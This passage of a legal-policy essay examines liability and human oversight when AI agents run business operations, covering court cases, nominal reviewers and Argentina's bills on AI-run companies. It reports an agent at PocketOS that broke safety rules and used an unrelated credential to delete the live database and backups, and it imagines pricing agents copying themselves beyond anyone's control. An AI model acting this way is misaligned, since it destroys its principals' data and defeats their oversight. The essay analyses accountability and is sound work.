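Willett called the Treasury's concerns about money laundering "undeniably legitimate" and suggested that Congress might update the 1970s law. His ruling depends on the meaning of one word in that law. It doesn't excuse the developers, who were not parties to the case, for giving up control. *The Fifth Circuit limits OFAC's ability to sanction crypto transactions*, by the law firm Reed Smith, concludes that the ruling leaves the Justice Department's power to prosecute people largely untouched.

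The ruling could still encourage developers to give up control. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit rules OFAC cannot sanction Tornado Cash* notes that the court's reasoning does not seem to apply to groups that keep some control over their software, as many do. A developer who wants to stay outside this particular law is therefore safer giving up all control than keeping a little, which is an example of the first half of the dilemma.

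Roman Storm's case in New York has not yet settled which of these approaches American criminal courts will follow. In August 2025 a jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, but it could not agree on two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to evade sanctions. Storm asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to acquit him despite the verdict. She heard arguments in April 2026 but had not ruled by late August, when she moved his retrial on the two open charges to 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026).

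At the April hearing, Failla asked a prosecutor whether merely creating Tornado Cash was a crime. He said no. When she asked about merely maintaining it, he appeared to suggest that it was, because law-abiding users' money helps hide criminals' money. "You were doing better before you started talking," she told him, as DL News' *Roman Storm defends Tornado Cash operation as judge weighs acquittal* reports. She also warned against reading too much into her questions.

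A developer's claim of technical inability would depend heavily on whether the crime is creating a tool or maintaining it. A developer who cannot change the tool's core can still obey a ban on maintaining it by stopping work, but cannot undo the crime of having created it without controls. A firm that runs AI agents is nearly always maintaining them, since agents need accounts, computing power and someone to pay the bills, so it can comply by ending that support.

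### What the rulings depended on

| Case | Claimed inability | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rylander | He did not have the records | Contempt upheld | Inability: he gave no usable evidence |
| Affordable Media | The foreign trustee refused | Contempt upheld | Inability: the couple still had control |
| Napster | The filter missed some songs | Service stayed off | Inability: the company could do more, or stay closed |
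| Skype | It could not intercept calls | Fine upheld | Self-made inability |
| Pertsev | He could not prevent abuse | Prison, appeal pending | Self-made inability, plus knowledge of the abuse |
| Van Loon | Nobody could change the contracts | Sanctions unlawful | Wording of the statute |
| Podchasov | Decryption would weaken everyone's security | Russia violated a user's rights | Right to private life |

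In the five cases that depended on a claim of inability to comply, the person or company making the claim lost. The two rulings that gave weight to inability came in challenges that users brought against a government, and neither excused anyone for breaking the law. The sample is small, and a case would seldom reach an appeals court if the company proved its inability early and the other side gave up. Still, these cases give a firm that cannot control its AI agents little reason to expect a court to excuse it.

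These cases give some support to the fifth premise of the argument for officer duties, that courts will not excuse an officer who lacks the power to intervene. The support is limited because three of the losing parties had more power than they admitted. The Andersons controlled their trust, Napster could improve its filter, and the trial judge found that Rylander had the records. Only Skype and Pertsev lost even though the courts largely accepted that they could not comply. Both had designed the systems in question, which an officer at a firm that rents its AI agents usually has not done.

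### The claim that the AI acted on its own

A firm may also argue that it isn't responsible because the AI acted autonomously, so the conduct wasn't the firm's own. This differs from pleading technical inability, where the firm admits that the agent's conduct is its own but says it could not prevent it. Firms often make both arguments after an accident, and the two can fail for different reasons.

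Air Canada made the second argument when it refused to honor a discount its chatbot had promised, calling the chatbot a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A Canadian tribunal disagreed and held the airline as responsible for the chatbot as for the rest of its website. In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) defends this result, arguing that if faulty AI excused companies, they would have a reason to replace their lawyers and doctors with AI even where the AI was worse, because they would avoid both the liability and the salaries. The same reasoning applies to AI systems that cannot be controlled.

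In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI-written summaries that appear above its search results. Google had argued that users can check the summaries and generally know not to trust AI blindly. Schneier reports that the court called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Tests earlier in the year had found mistakes in about 10% of the summaries, so Google may be unable to offer the feature without sometimes breaking the law. Like Napster, Google could improve the system or switch it off. Schneier thinks the ruling could be devastating for the feature if it survives, and that forcing Google to make serious errors extremely rare would be a good outcome.

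California has a similar rule in statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a civil defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in defence that the AI caused the alleged harm autonomously. Defendants may still raise other defences, including evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and other people's share of the fault.

AB 316 therefore leaves other defences open. If an agent at the retail chain sends a customer's address to a stranger, the chain cannot defend itself by saying that the agent decided to do this on its own. It can still argue that it had tested the agent, limited its access to customer files and installed a stop function, which an unannounced update from the developer then disabled. Under a fault-based rule, these facts are evidence of reasonable care, and the defence may succeed. The statute does not require a firm to have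 a stop function, and it gives nobody at the firm the power to use one.

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, took a related position at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, by the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026), he promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Ferguson said that when AI companies have claimed a system escaped human control, the records later showed that it had done what somebody told it to do. These remarks are one official's view and, as Brinsa rightly stresses, not law.

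Ferguson's account also doesn't fit every incident. At PocketOS, the software company that lost its database in April 2026, the agent broke explicit safety rules. After running into a password problem, it found another credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live data, which also erased the backups. The deletion took about nine seconds and required no human confirmation.

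No human could have noticed and stopped the deletion in nine seconds, so a court that looked only at those seconds would find that PocketOS was unable to prevent it. But as Brinsa observes, the agent never exceeded the access its credential gave it, and the cloud platform did not require a second step before deleting data. If the court looked at the previous month, it would find several people who could have prevented the loss. Not all of them worked for PocketOS, so a rule that simply blames "the company" leaves the parties much to argue about.

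In 2024, Ferguson dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, whose AI writing service could produce fake consumer reviews. He argued that the supplier of a product with lawful and unlawful uses should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use the product to break the law. This kind of knowledge was also a large part of the case against Pertsev.

### A firm that says it cannot halt its agents

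None of the inability cases involved an AI agent running a business, but they suggest how a court would treat such a case. Suppose a judge orders the retail chain to stop charging more at the checkout than the advertised price. The agents that set the prices keep overcharging, and the chain's lawyers tell the judge that nobody can stop them.

The most important factor will be whether the chain can still comply by any means, however crude. It could disconnect the agents from the tills, cancel their passwords or close the shops until staff have put the old price labels back. After Napster, a judge is unlikely to accept that the chain cannot obey just because it would lose a week's sales. A judge might decide differently if a shutdown would hurt people outside the firm. For example, a judge would hesitate to make a hospital switch off agents that schedule surgery, and might give it time to move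 the work to human staff first.

If the chain has no means of halting the agents, the court will want to know why. A chain that turned down the developer's stop function to save money is close to Skype and Pertsev. If the chain had a stop function and lost it when the developer updated the model overnight, it did not cause its own inability, at least on the first day, but if it is still running the agents a month later, it has chosen to operate without one. Warnings count heavily because they show that the chain knew what it was choosing. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, which discusses AI systems that rewrite their own code, argues that leaving out approval steps and reliable logs is a deliberate economic decision, since monitoring is expensive. It considers directors most exposed if they went ahead with a design after advisers told them it would make the system impossible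 to monitor. No court has yet ruled on that argument.

Missing logs would also make it harder for the chain to show that it could not comply. Under *Rylander* and *Affordable Media*, the chain has to prove its inability in detail, so it would need records of which controls existed, who tried them and what happened. A firm whose agents are truly out of control may also be unable to show what they did, so its evidence may be weakest when its claim is true. A recent drill in which staff tried and failed to halt the agents would be good evidence of inability, but also good evidence that the chain knew about the problem and carried on.

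The effect of inability also depends on the purpose of the proceedings. If the judge wants to force the chain to act, the matter should end once the chain proves that it currently cannot, whoever was to blame. If a regulator wants to punish the chain, an inability that the chain created is more likely to hurt its case than help it. If an overcharged customer wants the money back, inability will usually be irrelevant, because the chain can pay whether or not it can stop the agents.

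The head of operations is in a different position from the chain. A court can direct an order at a company's officers as well as the company, as it did with Rylander. An officer who joined last month, found no stop function and asked the board for one in writing cannot comply now and did not cause that inability, so should avoid contempt. The officer who chose the agents three years ago might also avoid it under the older rule that Marshall described, but could still face punishment for that choice under some other law.

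In some cases, even a crude remedy might not exist. Suppose the pricing agents have copied themselves to servers that neither the chain nor the developer controls, and are changing prices through a security hole that nobody can find. The chain could still stop overcharging its own customers by closing its shops, but if the copies started interfering with other retailers' prices, closing the shops would not stop them. A court could fine the chain for letting the agents out and ban the officer who installed them from holding such a post again, but the copies would continue changing prices.

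## Officers and reviewers who sign without deciding

A firm may have working stop controls and an officer with the right to use them, yet the officer may never decide anything. Suppose the retail chain's agents cannot pay a supplier until the head of operations clicks "approve". If she approves every payment unread, the chain makes the same payments it would have made without the button, but its records show that a human authorised them.

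### Figureheads and people who resemble them

A figurehead holds an office and its liabilities but does not make its decisions. A delegating officer also leaves most decisions to others, but chooses who makes them, sets limits, checks the work and steps in when something looks wrong. An overloaded reviewer has to judge every case, and may want to, but gets more cases than anyone could read. A scapegoat takes the blame for something that other people mostly controlled. That label describes what happens after the harm, so it can apply to a figurehead, an overloaded reviewer or a conscientious employee who happened to be on duty.

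An officer who delegates, one who is overloaded and one who is a figurehead may all sign the same form, so the signature doesn't show which kind of officer signed it. A head of operations is delegating if they cap payments at £50,000, have staff check fifty of them a week and lower the cap after a mistake. The same officer is overloaded if four hundred orders need their approval by 9 a.m. They are a figurehead if the board created the post because the law required a name, and somebody else instructs the AI agents. The human whom Argentina's bills would require in an AI-run firm could be any of the three.

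Some figureheads could have stopped the harm with a little effort, while others would have changed nothing even if they had objected loudly. The best-known court rulings on figureheads concern people who the judges believed could have stopped the harm.

### Directors in name only

Lillian Pritchard was a director of Pritchard & Baird, a family firm in New Jersey that brokered reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy from one another. Millions of dollars passed between insurers through the firm's account. From 1970 her sons Charles and William, who were taking over from their father, withdrew ever larger sums and recorded them as loans. Lillian resigned in December 1975, and the firm filed for bankruptcy the next day.

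The bankruptcy trustees sued her, and she died before the trial. In *Francis v. United Jersey Bank* (1978), the New Jersey Superior Court judge accepted that she had not known what her sons were doing. But she would have known if she had read the firm's annual financial statements, which were three or four pages long. The statement for January 1975 showed that Charles owed the firm about $4.4 million and William about $5.4 million. Charles had ordered that nobody else receive the statements, so she would have had to ask for them.

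Her estate's lawyers argued that she was a mere figurehead, that she was a housewife who had joined the board as a favour to her family, that she was old and grieving, and that her sons dominated her. The judge replied that in law "there is no such thing as a 'figurehead' director". He held her liable because a reasonably careful director would have discovered the withdrawals and acted to stop them, not simply because she was on the board. This standard is much stricter than Delaware's oversight duty, which an officer breaches only in bad faith.

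In *Francis v. United Jersey Bank* (1981), the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld a judgment of about $10.4 million against a director's estate. Kesten and Kraakman (2009), in *The Story of Francis v. United Jersey Bank*, point out that the director was liable for the entire loss despite having almost no involvement in the business.

The trial judge's weakest claim is that she could easily have stopped the thefts. He thought her two sons could hardly have resisted "any moderately firm objection", although he also described them as almost totally lacking in self-restraint. Still, she could have gone to a lawyer or warned the firm's customers, and the sons had reason to fear that because their thefts depended on secrecy. A director's disapproval will not stop AI agents, so an objection achieves nothing unless someone has the means to override them.

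The judge also had to explain an earlier case, in which a New Jersey court had cleared a woman who owned all the shares in her husband's company but took no part in running it. The company had misused one customer's money in a single transaction. The judge said the woman was cleared because the transaction was brief and looked legitimate, so even a diligent director might have missed it. The figurehead of an AI-run operation could often make the same defense. A careful officer would discover that an agent had been misdirecting payments for five years, but would have no warning before an agent deleted a database in nine seconds.

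Directors who are generally active can still sign a particular decision without making it. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (2011), the companies regulator sued the seven directors and the finance chief of Centro, a shopping-centre group. The accounts the board approved in September 2007 listed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term and left out guarantees of about US$1.75 billion.

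Justice Middleton described the directors as intelligent, experienced and conscientious. They had followed the usual practice, and both management and the auditors, PwC, had assured them that the accounts were correct. But he found that all seven had broken the law. They knew about the debts, or should have known, and would have spotted the error if they had read the accounts with that knowledge in mind. Australian law makes the directors themselves responsible for approving accounts, so they still had to read them carefully even though others could do the drafting.

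The directors relied on a 2010 New Zealand decision that cleared the board of Feltex Carpets over a similar error. The judge in that case called it "utterly unrealistic" to expect directors to master accounting standards that specialists struggle with. Middleton agreed that directors don't have to master them, but Centro's accounts stated the rule on short-term debt in plain English.

The Centro directors also complained about the volume of paper; one set of board documents ran to more than 1,180 pages. Middleton answered that a "board can control the information it receives", and can take more time to read it if necessary. An officer in charge of AI agents could similarly demand a four-page report instead of a thousand-page log. But Middleton limited his answer to financial statements, and accepted that volume might excuse a director who overlooked something less important. *Healey* also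 concerned one document that the law had singled out for personal attention once a year. Nobody can give that attention to four hundred orders a night, though an officer could give it to the limits on the agents' orders.

Both rulings imposed liability years after the harm. The Pritchard brothers began taking money in 1970, and the final judgment came in 1981. The sanctions in *Healey* were also mild. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey (No 2)* (2011), Justice Middleton of the Federal Court of Australia fined the chief executive A$30,000 and banned the finance chief from managing companies for two years. The six other directors were only declared to have broken the law and ordered to pay a share of the regulator's costs. He thought these penalties were enough to deter others.

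The threat of liability may well have been effective, because the directors in both cases had votes and either had the information in their papers or could have asked for it. They failed to give it their attention, and a director who knows that Mrs Pritchard was held liable has a good reason to pay it. The same threat does less for an officer whose agents have no stop function, because paying attention does not give the officer a way to stop them.

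### Signing by the thousand

In many US states, a lender must go to court to take a house from a borrower who has stopped paying. Lenders usually prove the debt with an affidavit, a sworn statement by someone who claims personal knowledge of the facts. After the housing crash, lenders needed huge numbers of them. Jeffrey Stephan, who worked for the lender GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 affidavits and other documents a month. That left him about a minute for each if he did nothing else. He checked the sums of money but did not read the rest or look at the attached documents.

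Stephan gave some of this testimony in June 2010, when a lawyer for a homeowner in Maine questioned him under oath. The court then set aside its ruling in the lender's favour. In September GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states, and other large lenders soon paused foreclosures too. In 2012 the five largest companies that handle mortgage payments settled with the federal government and 49 states for about $25 billion, over this and other abuses. Lenders maintained that most of the borrowers had stopped paying, which is probably true. But courts require the sworn statement to catch the cases where the borrower had not, and an officer who signs without reading won't catch them.

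Doctors' signatures served a similar purpose at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in two months.

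Cigna's PxDx system compares each treatment with the patient's diagnosis and flags combinations that are not on an approved list. Former employees said doctors then signed the rejections in batches without opening the patients' files. One recalled signing fifty in ten seconds. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, and said it had created the system to pay routine claims faster. PxDx is not an AI agent, but a doctor who approves an agent's rejections in batches would be in the same position.

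People at Cigna made their decisions when they wrote the list. Alan Muney, whose team created it, defends it as a cheap way to find claims that the company was entitled to refuse. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding a nerve test to the system would lead it to reject 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million. It added the test. An officer who sets limits for AI agents has the same kind of control, which can be real control over policy.

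A reviewer's sign-off is not a review of the individual case. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay for it. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his records and overturned the refusal. Few patients get that far, and Cigna expected only 5% to appeal.

Patients sued Cigna in California federal court in July 2023. At the end of March 2025, the judge let at least some of the six named plaintiffs pursue claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition, Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports. He dismissed their claims for denied benefits but allowed them to try again, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025).

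InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* adds that the judge accepted Cigna's argument that three of the plaintiffs could not show that PxDx had rejected their claims. Patients can hardly know in advance whether it did, since a rejection letter with a doctor's name on it looks much the same whether or not the doctor opened the file. Only two named plaintiffs remained by August 2026, when both sides asked for more time in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The two sides had not yet argued over whether the case can go ahead as a class action, and no trial has tested ProPublica's account.

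### The Uber drivers' case

Article 22 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect a person. A company can avoid the restriction by involving a human, so courts have a direct reason to examine whether the human review is real or token.

Uber drivers in the UK and Portugal went to the Dutch courts after Uber accused them of fraud and closed their accounts, effectively dismissing them. Uber replied that its software only flagged suspicious patterns, and that a specialist team in Kraków then investigated, with two members having to agree before an account was closed. A lower court accepted this explanation in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in April 2023, finding that the human involvement was little more than symbolic.

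The court was persuaded largely by what Uber failed to show, including what qualifications or knowledge the Kraków staff had. Nobody from the company had spoken to the drivers before they were dismissed, so the reviewers had not heard any explanation that might have changed their minds. A second signature added nothing, because two people whose only information comes from the software are likely to agree with it and with each other.

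The court treated the dismissals as automated decisions and ordered Uber to explain them. Without punishing the reviewers, it denied Uber the legal advantage their signatures were supposed to provide, much as the court in Maine did when it set aside the ruling that rested on Stephan's affidavit. This approach may do more for control than suing a figurehead, because the firm loses out if the review is a formality. The firm must either make the review real or admit that the decision is automated and accept the duties that follow.

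### The moral crumple zone

More often, the blame falls on the person nearest the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person's position a "moral crumple zone". A human with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside.

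Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies the idea to a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver was streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. She later pleaded guilty to a lesser charge and received probation.

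The driver fits Elish's description only in part. She had a working brake and a duty to watch the road, so she had some control. But Uber had designed an operation that depended on one person staying alert while the car did nearly all the driving, and experiments on supervision suggest that people do this unreliably. Social workers who use software to assess families are a clearer example. Htin observes that they face blame for ignoring the data if they overrule the software and a child is harmed, and for enforcing bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

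Even so, removing the human could leave victims worse off. A named person can answer questions, which helped in the foreclosure scandal. GMAC's files contained thousands of affidavits that looked proper. A homeowner's lawyer discovered the problem by asking the man who had signed them whether he had read them. If software had produced the documents unsigned, the lawyer would not have known whom to ask, and GMAC could have sent a witness who knew only the official procedure.

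This is a good argument for having someone who must explain, but a weaker one for penalizing that person. Heavy personal penalties can make people less willing to talk. Rylander, the company president who claimed not to have his companies' records, refused to answer questions because the answers might incriminate him. A figurehead can also explain only so much. Stephan could reveal that he hadn't read the affidavits, but he couldn't vouch for their contents. An officer who knows nothing about the agents could confirm that nobody supervised them, but investigators would still need to question whoever wrote the agents' instructions.

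### Signs that control is only nominal

A regulator, a board or a worried officer can check for nominal control before anything goes wrong. The time a reviewer spends on each decision is the easiest thing to measure. At an ordinary reading speed of 250 words a minute, 1.2 seconds is enough for five words. No single minimum is right for every decision, so the time should be compared with what a competent person needs to read the material. Averages can mislead. A reviewer who spends one second on each of 99 routine cases and 20 minutes on an unusual one averages 13 seconds, and may be doing the job well.

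The reviewer's rate of disagreement with the system is harder to interpret, because a low rate, like a year without overrides, may only mean that the agents work well. Even the Cigna figures don't settle this, because ProPublica could not establish how many PxDx claims Cigna approved. A firm can test the reviewer by mixing in decisions it knows to be wrong, with a safeguard that stops them from taking effect. If the reviewer approves 45 of 50 planted errors, the agents' quality does not explain the low disagreement rate.

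Reviewers also need to see the underlying file, the grounds for the recommendation and, where someone's job or money is at stake, that person's account. They must know enough to judge this material. Uber's defence failed on these points. Htin describes one way to make reviewers use the material they are given. A judge would have to enter reasons for a sentence before seeing the software's risk score, and then reconcile the two if they differ.

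The consequences of refusing to sign are the hardest to see from outside and may matter most. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared. A 2024 investigation, republished by the doctors' group PNHP, reported that Cigna also set a four-minute target for deciding whether to approve expensive treatment in advance. Doctors told a colleague that they couldn't do the job well in that time, and one said the company had threatened to fire her for working too slowly. The 2012 mortgage settlement addressed this by barring the companies from paying staff for volume in ways that encouraged haste. In an AI-run operation, an investigator could ask what happened to the last person who rejected an agent's decision, and whether the reviewer's bonus depends on how much work the agents complete.

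A firm can fake some of these signs. If a regulator measures time per decision, the firm can make the "approve" button appear only after thirty seconds, whether or not the reviewer uses that time to review the case. Results from planted errors are harder to fake, provided that someone outside the reviewer's department chooses the errors. None of these checks shows whether a refusal stops the agent. Testing that requires a drill on the live system.

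Arithmetic can sometimes show that an officer is signing without deciding. If the head of operations needs two minutes to check an order, checking four hundred would take more than thirteen hours, so if she signs them all each morning, she cannot be checking each one. She could check the thirty largest in an hour, and the chain could then truthfully record that its agents placed the other 370 on their own.

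## Company laws that require a human in an AI-run firm

The head of operations who signs four hundred orders each morning holds a post that her company chose to create. Company law can also create such a post by requiring a business to name a human before it is legally recognised. Even a retail chain with no human staff would then have to name someone. That person's control over the AI agents would depend on the powers that come with the post, but most of these laws deal mainly with its liabilities.

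### Human directors, and ways round them

Delaware's corporation statute requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human. Because the board may not give away its authority over the company, the directors keep the legal right to switch off the AI agents. But the statute allows a board with only one director, who can live anywhere, and it doesn't require directors to understand the agents or have access to the systems the agents run on.

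A founder who dislikes even this rule can choose a different form. In a limited liability company (LLC), the owners, called members, write most of their own rules in an operating agreement. Delaware allows another company to manage an LLC. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that US law already lets software direct an LLC with no humans in it at all:

1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
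2. The founder adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to act as a particular piece of software decides.
3. The founder leaves, under a clause that keeps the company going without members.

The software gets most of the benefits of being a legal person by directing one, without becoming one itself. The third step, which leaves the LLC without members, works in some states but may not in others. A model statute that many states have copied ends an LLC after 90 days without a member, and Bayern reads this as a default that the LLC's agreement can change. Delaware dissolves an LLC without members unless somebody intervenes. As an alternative, Bayern suggests having two companies own each other, so that each always has a member. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, disputes Bayern's whole reading of the LLC statutes, and a judge might well refuse to reach a result that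 no legislature intended.

If Bayern is right, nobody in such a company has even the formal authority to override the software, because the agreement makes the software's decisions binding. US states do require companies to name a registered agent, a person or firm that accepts legal papers. The agent gives an injured customer somewhere to send a lawsuit, but has no power over what the company does.

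Wyoming went further in 2021 by letting decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) register as LLCs. A DAO holds money and makes decisions through smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, and its members usually vote with digital tokens. The Marshall Islands passed a similar law in 2022. Neither law requires a human director, but Wyoming's requires that members or others be able to update the smart contracts, which would rule out immutable ones like Tornado Cash's.

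Wyoming's rule is unusual in company law because it concerns the technical means of control, not just the person in charge. It doesn't specify who must be able to update the software or how quickly. If an update requires a week-long member vote and the software pays suppliers every hour, 168 rounds of payments will go out before anyone can correct the software.

### The Argentine government's bill

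Argentina has debated these questions more openly in 2026 than any other country. On 29 May, President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to replace the 1972 companies law. The existing law does not provide for a company without persons, either humans or companies that humans represent, according to El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina*. The bill would let AI agents or robots run a company that signs contracts and holds assets, without needing human shareholders, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*.

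The bill covers both automated companies and DAOs, which press reports often confuse. An automated company could use AI to run its operations and make administrative decisions. According to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026), the original text did not specify that a human had to answer for these companies. For DAOs, article 260 requires human administrators, whose names go on a public register. Stanciuc adds that a DAO needs a human legal representative for any act that requires a person's signature. DAOs therefore had a firmer human requirement than automated companies, even though they were designed to be the most autonomous format.

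The administrators of a DAO would be liable for their own intentional wrongdoing, for abusing their powers, and for breaking the law, the company's statutes or the instructions of its competent body. If the software caused harm, the company would pay for it from its assets. These rules give administrators little reason to demand a stop function and could discourage them from using one. If the members voted to keep the purchasing software running and an administrator halted it after noticing strange payments, the administrator would have disobeyed an instruction and would have to show that the law required the halt.

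Under article 265 of the bill, a DAO can dissolve if it permanently loses access to its protocol, the program it runs on, through no fault of its members. Dissolution ends the company's legal existence, but the program could keep running.

The bill also includes a human promoter, who signs the founding document and organises the company's creation. Stanciuc, citing legal analyses of the draft, says the promoter has unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. On a narrower reading, the promoter shares liability for those obligations only until the company is properly registered and takes them over. Both accounts could be right, since liability can be unlimited in amount and still end within weeks. Either way, it covers only debts from setting the company up. If the agents started paying the wrong supplier in their third year, the promoter would have no duty or means to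 stop them.

Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister and the bill's main sponsor, defended the bill in the Senate on 24 June, saying he saw no reason to think non-human companies would be less safe than others (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). Senators had doubts about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). Daniel Bensusán, vice-chair of the committee handling the bill, objected that nobody would answer for the harm such companies caused (La Arena, 2026, *Bensusán cuestionó sociedades de IA*).

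Sturzenegger may be right about how often these companies would cause harm, but that doesn't answer Bensusán's question about what happens afterwards. The legal newspaper Diario Judicial raised a related problem in *Noticias del día* (2026). Liability often depends on proof of intent, but an automated company may have no human operator whose intent a court could examine.

### The rival bill

Marcela Pagano, a member of Argentina's lower house, agrees with the government that the 1972 law is out of date, but she has proposed a bill that would always require a human. The bill, known as SIMOSO, is set out in the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*. Pagano's slogan for it is "Argentina in 24 hours, but without phantom companies". An entrepreneur could register a low-risk company within a day but would face stricter accountability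 once it was running.

Under SIMOSO, an automated company is one that carries out its ordinary operations wholly or partly through algorithms or AI, without needing human employees for daily tasks. It would have full legal personality and limited liability. Article 21 requires it to name at least one human living in Argentina, on a permanent basis, as responsible for compliance. That person would answer for the automated system's lawful operation and for the company's obligations to workers, consumers and the tax authority. Officials and courts would attribute the company's actions to that person.

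If the post stays empty for 30 days, the company's limited liability is suspended for obligations that arise during the vacancy. Administrators and owners who agreed to or tolerated the vacancy would have to pay those obligations themselves. Limited liability returns once the company names somebody, but only for later obligations.

This is a strong incentive to fill the post, but none of SIMOSO's 57 articles gives the holder the power to stop the system. Article 21 lists what the person is accountable for but provides no right to halt the agents, change their instructions, enter the company's accounts or refuse a new version of the software. Other articles provide something closer to control, but to other people. Article 23 requires the company to keep records from which the authorities and the courts can reconstruct important automated decisions. Article 49 would make the passwords to the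 company's digital wallets available in an insolvency so that a liquidator can sell the remaining assets, but the responsible human gets no such access while the company is trading.

SIMOSO is harsher in this respect than the American responsible corporate officer doctrine, which requires proof that the officer had the power to prevent the violation. Article 21 has no such condition, although an Argentine court might read one into it.

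Article 20 suggests that diligence would help the responsible human avoid liability. It creates a voluntary register of critical algorithms and AI systems, and if a company registers its systems and keeps the entries up to date, the law presumes that the responsible human was diligent. This presumption would be pointless if diligence made no difference to liability. A claimant could still rebut it by proving that the person was careless, but a company can earn it with paperwork. Suppose an automated lender registers its loan agents and updates the entry every month, while the responsible human has never seen a loan decision. A borrower whom the agents wrongly refused would have to prove the lack of diligence, and the lender would hold most of the evidence.

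A figurehead could fill the post, because SIMOSO doesn't require technical knowledge or limit how many companies one person can serve. A company could also dismiss a responsible human who asked awkward questions and appoint someone more agreeable on day 29, without consequence under the vacancy rule. A cautious lawyer might refuse the post unless the company provided a stop function, but the company needs to find only one person in the country who will accept without one.

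Official checks are unlikely to reveal whether the responsible human can stop the company's AI-run operations. The registry could audit up to 5% of companies in the simplified scheme each year, so even at the maximum rate an average company would wait 20 years for an audit. The registry could audit companies in riskier sectors more often. But the audits concern whether the company's declarations are true and whether it protects third parties. An inspector could confirm that the responsible human exists and lives in Argentina without asking whether that person has the power to stop operations.

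The human has more power in SIMOSO's new one-person company, where article 30 makes the sole owner the responsible human. An owner can normally cancel the contract for the agents, change their budget or close the business, and no superior can punish the owner for doing so. But this power comes from ownership, so the owner would have it without article 30.

### The change announced in August 2026

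The Senate committee took up the government's bill again on 11 August, Ybarra (2026) reported in *Senado*. Eight days later Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced that automated companies would need a responsible person after all. Each company's administrative body would need at least one member sufficiently qualified to control automated systems. iProfesional reports that Bullrich described the aim as concrete, physical, human control, so that someone would still be responsible if one of these companies caused a disaster.

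But the member Bullrich described was a *persona jurídica*, a legal person, which normally means a company or similar organisation. In the same session Bullrich also spoke of "responsables físicos", humans who would be responsible. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) and iProfesional both report that either a human or a legal person could fill the role. Bullrich may have misspoken. The wording was still under negotiation, so these remarks are the best guide to what the governing party intended.

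Allowing a legal person to qualify could greatly weaken human control, because specialist firms could sell their services as qualified members, much as firms now sell registered addresses. Suppose one of them has four employees and sits on the boards of 200 automated companies. Each employee covers 50 companies, and in a 40-hour week can give each of them 48 minutes. If a company's agents place 400 orders a night, or 2,800 a week, that is about one second per order, slightly less than Cigna's doctors spent on each claim. One automated company could even sit on the board of another. Drafters could prevent this by requiring the member firm to appoint a named human, but Bullrich described no such requirement.

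The requirement to be qualified still improves on SIMOSO, whose responsible human did not have to know anything about software. A member who understands the agents is more likely to notice a problem and know what would fix it. But being qualified to control the agents does not give the member control of them.

The bill has made little visible progress since then. In August the government did not expect a full Senate vote before the second week of September. On 27 September experts were still attacking the plan as a "laboratory of artificial impunity" in a report by the news agency EFE, which ABC Color published as *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026). The bill gives legal personality to companies that AI might run, so EFE's description of it as giving legal personality to AI goes too far.

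No vote appears to have followed. The government called Congress into extraordinary sessions for December, but the companies bill is not among the 11 agenda items listed in Política Argentina's *Javier Milei oficializó la convocatoria a sesiones extraordinarias en el Congreso* (2026). Congress may debate only the listed items, according to Diario Panorama's *El Gobierno convocó al Congreso a sesiones extraordinarias durante todo diciembre* (2026). Unless the government adds the bill or calls further sessions, senators will have to wait until ordinary sessions begin in March 2027 to debate it.

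### How much authority each version provides

The table applies the five tests of real authority to the three posts that the Argentine proposals would create. The original rules for automated companies have no column because they apparently required no human.

| Test | DAO administrator (May bill) | Responsible human (SIMOSO) | Qualified board member (August change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal right | Probable, but subject to instructions | Not granted | Shared with the rest of the board |
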